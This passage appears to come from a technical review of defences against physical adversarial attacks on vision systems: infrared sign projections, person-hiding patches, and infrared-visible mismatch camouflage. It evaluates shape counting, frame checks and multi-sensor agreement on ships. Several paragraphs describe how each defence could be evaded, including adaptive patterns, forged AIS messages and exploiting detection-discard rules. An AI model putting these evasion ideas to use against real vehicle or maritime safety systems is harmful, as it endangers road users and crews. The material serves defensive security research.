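Zimmer and colleagues designed a detector for their own attack, which projects near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. Signs normally have simple designs, and the projected patterns add many shapes to them. The detector uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines the separate shapes in an image, and flags any sign with more shapes than a set threshold.

They report an F1 score of up to 99%. This score combines the precision and recall of the detector's warnings:

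F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

All the test images came from physical recordings. Most showed attacked signs, which makes a high F1 score easy to reach. The last column shows the F1 score of a detector that flags every image.

| Recording | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | F1 if every image is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still camera | 2.05% of 400 | 0% of 54 | 99% | 94% |
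| Moving car | 25.3% of 1,158 | 3.4% of 476 | 85% | 83% |

The shape counter is far better than the useless detector because it rarely flags normal signs, but the F1 scores don't show this. They also understate how much worse the shape counter did from a moving car, where it missed a quarter of the attacked images. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the decline to distant signs, which are too small to segment well.

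The researchers chose the thresholds using the test images, so performance on new recordings could be worse. The best threshold was 22 shapes for the still camera and 9 for the moving car. A working system would probably need to adjust the threshold to the size of the sign.

They did not test an adaptive attack on this defence. An attacker could penalise patterns with many separate shapes and search for one with a few large areas, though such a pattern might fool the classifier less often. Even a perfect alarm would only flag the sign as suspect, without identifying which sign it was.

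The comparison with other defences is also rough, because Zimmer and colleagues tested those defences on stored images with simulated infrared light. In these tests, the attack succeeded 62% to 68% of the time against image smoothing or adversarial training.

### Checking successive frames

A frame check follows each object over time. If the tracker predicts a stop sign at a certain place but the classifier suddenly labels it a speed limit sign, the system can flag the change. The check works best against attacks that succeed only intermittently.

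Zimmer and colleagues argue that such checks would do little against their attack, although they did not run one. In one video from a moving car, the model gave the same wrong answer on 162 of 163 frames. A check would have had more evidence in their least successful drive, where the attack failed on about a fifth of the frames. If a person wears a patch from the moment they come into view, the tracker may have no earlier detection to compare with.

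### Checking agreement between sensors

A detailed test of agreement between sensors comes from ships. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, combined a visible-light camera, radar and AIS, the radio system with which ships broadcast their identity and position. A separate YOLOv8 model detects objects in each source. The system checks whether the other sources also report the object, whether the positions match, and whether the size that a ship broadcasts fits its radar echo. It then adjusts the original confidence score C:

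C_final = C + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, limited to the range 0 to 1

Each s is +1 if the object passes that check and −1 if it fails, and each δ sets how much the check counts. If C is 0.8 and every δ is 0.2, the score of an object that fails all three checks drops to 0.2.

Walter and colleagues tested the method on recordings from an uncrewed boat and in trials at sea. They measured loss, the gap between the system's confidence and the truth. In the best cases, the method reduced loss by 100% for patches and false signals, and by 35% for successful attacks that perturbed several inputs. Coordinated attacks could fool a simpler fusion system, for example by sending a false AIS message that reports an oil tanker near a buoy that shows up on radar. The size check is meant to catch this, because the buoy's radar echo is too small for a tanker.

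The system had no thermal camera, and colour and thermal images disagree more often for reasons other than an attack. At night, a thermal camera may be the only one that detects a pedestrian. Lowering the confidence of every unconfirmed detection would suppress false objects but could also suppress the detection of this pedestrian. Against patches that hide people, it is safer to keep a detection from either camera and recheck any mismatch, though this causes more false alarms.

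Even this rule needs at least one detector to find the person. In the NORP clothing trial, the separate visible and thermal detectors each missed more than 60% of people. An agreement check could have flagged only the people found by exactly one detector, who made up between 3% and 74% of the total, depending on how much the misses overlapped. Long and colleagues also designed their colour-printed pattern to mislead both detectors at once. Huang and colleagues report that in their simulated scenes, targets with MEC-Patch disappeared or lost more than 0.4 of their confidence score, with consistent effects in both bands.

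CamoShift, a newer attack from *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), combines natural-looking camouflage with a deliberate mismatch between where objects appear in the visible and infrared images. This creates conflicting features inside a fused detector. A separate check that the two images agree might detect the mismatch, but a rule that discards unmatched detections would help the attacker hide the object.
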